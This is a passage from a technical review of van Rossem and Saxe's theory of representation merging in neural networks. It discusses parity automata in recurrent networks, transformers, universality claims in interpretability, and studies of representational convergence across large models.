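Van Rossem and Saxe counted 103,460 pairs of states that merged, and the two states in every pair agreed on all future outputs. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because two sequences with the same representation get the same output, so a network that fits its training data can hardly merge sequences with different targets. The fact that so many pairs merged at all is stronger evidence, since the network could have fitted the data with the tree alone.

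Better evidence comes from varying the amount of data and the scale of the starting weights. Every network fitted its training set, but with too little data or too large weights, accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols stayed at chance (0.5). With enough data and small enough weights, it jumped to 1.0, as the merger condition predicts. Van Rossem and Saxe also checked that the average distance between representations grew throughout training, so the states did not merge just because all the representations were shrinking.

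Many pairs that could have merged did not, possibly because they never came close to each other. The final automaton therefore had far more than two states. A standard algorithm for simplifying automata removed the redundant states, leaving the two that the task requires.

The adapted equations do not explain the tree. They allow the distance between two sequences that agree on all future outputs only to fall, but many such pairs first moved apart. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore built a second model with nine variables, in which the two representations can learn at different speeds. A longer sequence passes through the same weights more often, so its representation should move faster. Pairs with very different lengths did move apart more often before merging. This explanation is reasonable, but it goes beyond the original three equations.

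The results were qualitatively similar with tanh units, with an artificial jump in the output map, and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies linear recurrent networks, many of which can represent an exact solution but fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Networks that add the input directly to the hidden state fitted sequences of 32 symbols but failed on longer ones. Networks of the same width, trained on the same data but without that addition, worked on sequences of up to 512 symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe's nonlinear network also adds its input directly, yet it generalised. Whether a network learns the automaton therefore depends on details of its architecture that the merger condition either leaves in the unknown constant C or omits.

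### Transformers

Van Rossem and Saxe also looked for merging in a one-layer transformer that learned subtraction modulo 96, where results wrap around as on a clock. They found no clear merging in its hidden representations, but in the attention matrix, which holds the weights each position gives to the others, the number of distinct states rose and then fell, much as in the recurrent network. When they changed the task to modular addition, the attention patterns again merged while the number of hidden states kept rising.

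The theory concerns hidden representations, so this result counts against applying it directly to transformers. Van Rossem and Saxe did not derive the merging in the attention matrix from their equations, and the merging depends on how close two states must be to count as one. With a much larger or smaller threshold, they counted either a single state or every possible state throughout training. They conclude that it is still unclear how a transformer could build an algorithm from such mergers.

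### Replication

No independent group appears to have replicated either study by December 2026. Other papers, such as *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024), cite the 2024 paper, but a citation doesn't show that anyone repeated its experiments. Zhang and colleagues, including Saxe, trained six kinds of network, one of them with attention, to illustrate their separate theory of saddle points, so their results don't replicate the two-point test. Repeating the original experiments should be fairly easy because the networks are small and van Rossem and Saxe have published the code for the parity study.

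## What the theory supports in claims that networks learn the same things

### Three claims about universality

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a trained network computes its outputs, often by analyzing one network in detail. Their findings are more useful if they also hold for other networks. A shared law of training could be a reason to expect this, depending on what the networks are claimed to share.

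The most modest claim, about geometry, is that different networks place the same inputs at similar relative distances from each other. A separate claim is that networks learn the same features (directions or units that respond to a recognisable property of the input) and the same circuits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this idea to Olah and colleagues (2020), who described networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which is that networks with different objectives, data and even types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

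Two networks can have the same representational distances but different features. The two-unit network from the first section returns its input correctly with encoder and decoder weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and equally well with weights of 1 and 0. The representational distance between the inputs 1 and 2 is 1 in both cases, but both units respond to the input with the first set of weights, and only one does with the second. Two networks can also carry out the same algorithm with quite different distances.

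Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, from strong universality, in which their representations approach a single form. They find support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. The strong version has less support, because the evidence for it comes mostly from similarity scores that later studies found fragile. If only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to another.

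### What the equations predict

Van Rossem and Saxe's equations contain distances but no terms for neurons, features or circuits. Rotating all of a network's representations can change what every unit responds to, but it doesn't change any quantity in the equations. The theory is therefore relevant only to the geometric side of strong universality.

The theory predicts strong universality for networks trained on the same task if they start with tiny weights and each has a single ratio of effective learning rates for all pairs of inputs. In the formula for tiny initial weights, only that ratio differs between networks, so two architectures trained on the same data would agree on all relative distances between representations and differ only in overall scale. However, the formula comes from a model of two data points, and it matched the distances in the MNIST network only loosely.

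The same formula predicts that networks will learn different representations when their tasks differ. Suppose the inputs are photographs of a black cat, a black dog and a white dog. A network that learns to name the species should merge the two dogs, while a network that learns to name the colour should merge the two black animals. The black dog then has a different nearest neighbour in each network. Large initial weights can also cause representations to differ.

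Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about models with different objectives and data, so it lies mostly outside the theory. Different objectives can require the same distinctions. For example, labelling photographs and predicting the words of captions both require a network to tell cats from dogs. But this isn't enough to extend the theory, because the formula also contains the distance between the inputs, and the distance between two photographs in pixels has little to do with the distance between their captions. Barez and colleagues state the hypothesis for models trained on similar tasks, which is much closer to the conditions under which the theory predicts agreement.

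The theory comes closest to supporting weak universality in the recurrent parity network, which reduced to a two-state automaton once van Rossem and Saxe removed its redundant states. However, the smallest automaton for a task is unique, so any network that solves parity with finitely many states reduces to the same two, however it learned them. Agreement between networks at this level therefore follows from correct outputs alone. The theory offers even less on the algorithms of transformers, whose hidden representations showed no clear merging.

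### One function, many representations

Identical outputs barely constrain a network's representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every solution that a two-layer linear network has for a given task. Let W₁ be the encoder's weight matrix, W₂ the decoder's, and Q any invertible matrix. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representations but not the outputs. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task exactly.

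They did much the same with a nonlinear network. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST from small weights, then reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

Braun and colleagues then asked which constraints would force a network to have task-specific representations, whose similarities depend only on the training data. Good performance on new data is not enough, and neither is robustness to noise in the inputs. In a linear network both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for the elephant as for a tidier solution. Robustness to noise in the weights does force task-specific representations. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error is proportional, up to a constant, to

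||W₁X||² + ||W₂||²,

where X is the matrix of inputs. All the solutions that minimise this sum have the same similarities between their representations.

If every weight in the two-unit network receives independent noise of the same size, the extra error grows with the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for the solution with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, about 100 when the encoder weights are ten times larger and the decoder weights ten times smaller, and about 400 at the end of the lazy run. The run from small weights ended with a sum of 2, the lowest possible. It reached the most robust solution without noise in training because its layers started small and balanced and learned at the same speed.

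The result is compatible with van Rossem and Saxe's theory because Braun and colleagues describe all the solutions that exist and explicitly set aside how training reaches one of them, which is what van Rossem and Saxe try to explain for a pair of inputs. An elephant-shaped solution would count against the theory only if ordinary training from small weights arrived at it. In the MNIST experiment, such training produced task-specific representations, and Braun and colleagues had to run a separate optimisation to get the elephant-shaped ones.

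The result is more troubling for researchers who infer shared computation from similar representations. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's representations from another's. The accuracy of the predictions depended mainly on whether the representations were task-specific, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

### Other routes to agreement

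The saddle-to-saddle mechanism that Zhang and colleagues describe works because a wide network can behave like a narrow one. For instance, two units with equal weights receive equal updates, so their weights stay equal. A network that starts from small weights can therefore learn the best solution available to a single effective unit, stall on a plateau, and then begin using another.

A unit is a neuron in a fully connected network, a kernel (a small filter applied across the whole image) in a convolutional network, and a head in an attention layer, so "simple" means something different in each case. A linear network learns maps of increasing rank, a ReLU network adds kinks to its function, and an attention model adds heads. Networks that share this mechanism can pass through quite different functions during training, so universal dynamics do not guarantee that they represent the data similarly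 at any given stage.

The cause of the plateaus also varies. In linear networks they come from the data, because the network learns stronger correlations between inputs and targets faster. In a simplified form of attention they come from the random starting weights, because a larger head grows disproportionately fast. If each head grew according to dv/dt = v², and two heads started at 0.01 and 0.005, the second would still be below 0.01 when the first reached 1. Zhang and colleagues correctly predicted that adding heads would shorten the plateaus and that widening a linear network would hardly affect them.

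Their analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks. Networks with large random weights generally do not learn in these stages, and networks of tanh units probably do not either. A tanh network did follow van Rossem and Saxe's equations, but on a task with only one difference to learn.

*Neural Thermodynamics* explains agreement between networks by noise and symmetry. In practice, training takes steps of finite size on random batches of data. To a first approximation, this is equivalent to adding a term to the loss:

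(η/4) · E||g||²,

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient on a batch, and E is the average over batches. Changing the weights by Q and Q⁻¹ leaves the original loss the same but usually changes this term. Training therefore favours solutions with small gradients among those that fit the data equally well. The perfect alignment that the paper proves for deep linear networks occurs at the minimum of this modified loss, where every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale.

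This holds even if one network receives its inputs through an arbitrary invertible linear transformation. That conflicts with van Rossem and Saxe's formula, because stretching the inputs in one direction changes some input distances more than others, and so changes the relative distances the formula gives between representations. In the paper's experiments, pairs of six-layer networks trained on randomly transformed MNIST images still ended up aligned, with both linear and tanh units. This favours the noise account in this setting, though it doesn't directly test van Rossem and Saxe's equations, which assume very small steps without noise. But the result does mean that similar representations are weak evidence that two networks followed those equations.

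Braun and colleagues suggest that a preference for small weights could make representations agree, while *Neural Thermodynamics* proves that weight decay without noise breaks the agreement. These claims are compatible because the effect depends on the training data. In a two-layer linear network, the solutions with the smallest weights have the same representational similarities whenever the training data are the same, but those similarities change if one network's inputs are transformed.

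*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* studies a related balance within a single layer, between gradient noise, which spreads representations out, and weight decay, which pulls them in. When the two balance, the layer's representations, weights and gradients can align. Constant fluctuations in the weights often spoil this alignment, and alignment within a layer would not by itself show that two networks had learned the same thing.

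The quality and amount of data matter too. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied pairs of identical two-layer linear networks that learn the same noisy rule from separate samples, starting from small weights. Let α be the number of samples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let SNR be the strength of the signal relative to the noise. When α is greater than 1, the correlation between what the two encoder maps learn is

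ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)).

If signal and noise are equally strong, ρ is 0.91 at α = 11 and 0.5 at α = 2, but only 0.09 at α = 1.1. Small weights, a shared architecture and a shared underlying rule are therefore not enough for agreement. This is consistent with Van Rossem and Saxe's theory, because networks trained on separate samples with separate noise have different inputs and targets. Umar and Laio saw the same dip in nonlinear networks, where closer alignment did not always come with better generalisation.

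### Measurements on large models

The evidence for convergence in large models comes from networks that have finished training. Huh and colleagues compared models by their kernels, which hold the inner products between the representations of all pairs of inputs and so determine all the distances. They scored similarity by how much two models' lists of nearest neighbours for the same input overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues also gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models. Language models that predicted text better tended to align more closely with the vision models.

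Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size can inflate the measured similarity between networks' representations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a global similarity score, is positive for wide representations even when they are unrelated. Deeper models also have an advantage, because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which image went with which caption, recalculated the best score each time, and counted only the similarity above this chance level.

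Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on neighbour overlap, because with ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs, unrelated models would share only about 1% of their neighbours. More capable models thus matched more closely in which inputs they placed near each other, but the researchers found no such match in the distances themselves, even at short range. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

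None of this tests van Rossem and Saxe's mechanism, because the models had different inputs and objectives and nobody followed their representations during training. But it does make the theory a less attractive explanation of convergence, because the theory predicts distances, while the agreement that best survived the correction is about neighbours.

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction may have removed the global trend. The chance level of a maximum over layers rises with the effective dimension of the representations, so subtracting it can penalise larger models. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop that Shi and colleagues could predict from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers, halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction. Their argument does not establish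 global convergence, which they conclude remains an open question. They also acknowledge that Huh and colleagues claimed agreement on all distances on the basis of neighbour overlap, a much weaker test.

Shi and colleagues also answer an objection from *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, which found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs. An input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger set, so the test becomes stricter. In several of their comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stayed nearly stable when they increased the number of neighbours with the size of the set.

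Usama and Chang (2026) raise a different challenge in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They measured the similarity between language models before and after training. Across 14 models and 800 reasoning problems, the average CKA between models fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that the models start out alike because they share the transformer architecture, and that learning then makes them less alike.

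The size of the drop is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives averages for trained models of 0.830 on easy problems and 0.897 on hard ones, and against those figures the drop would mostly disappear. Still, the comparison shows why a high score after training is not enough by itself to establish that training produced the similarity. This result neither confirms nor contradicts van Rossem and Saxe's theory, which describes how distances change within one network and makes no prediction for models trained on different data. A proper test in language models would have to follow the same pairs of inputs from the random starting weights onwards.

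Usama and Chang also found that models can have similar representations without reasoning similarly. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. If this pattern holds generally, findings about how one model processes its input should transfer to other models more easily than findings about how it produces an answer.

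Like Gröger and colleagues, they say that their results limit the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it. Its defenders can reply that the hypothesis predicts more similar representations as trained models become more capable, which a comparison with untrained models does not measure. Shared architecture also cannot easily explain why a vision model and a language model represent images and their captions similarly, since one receives pixels and the other text.
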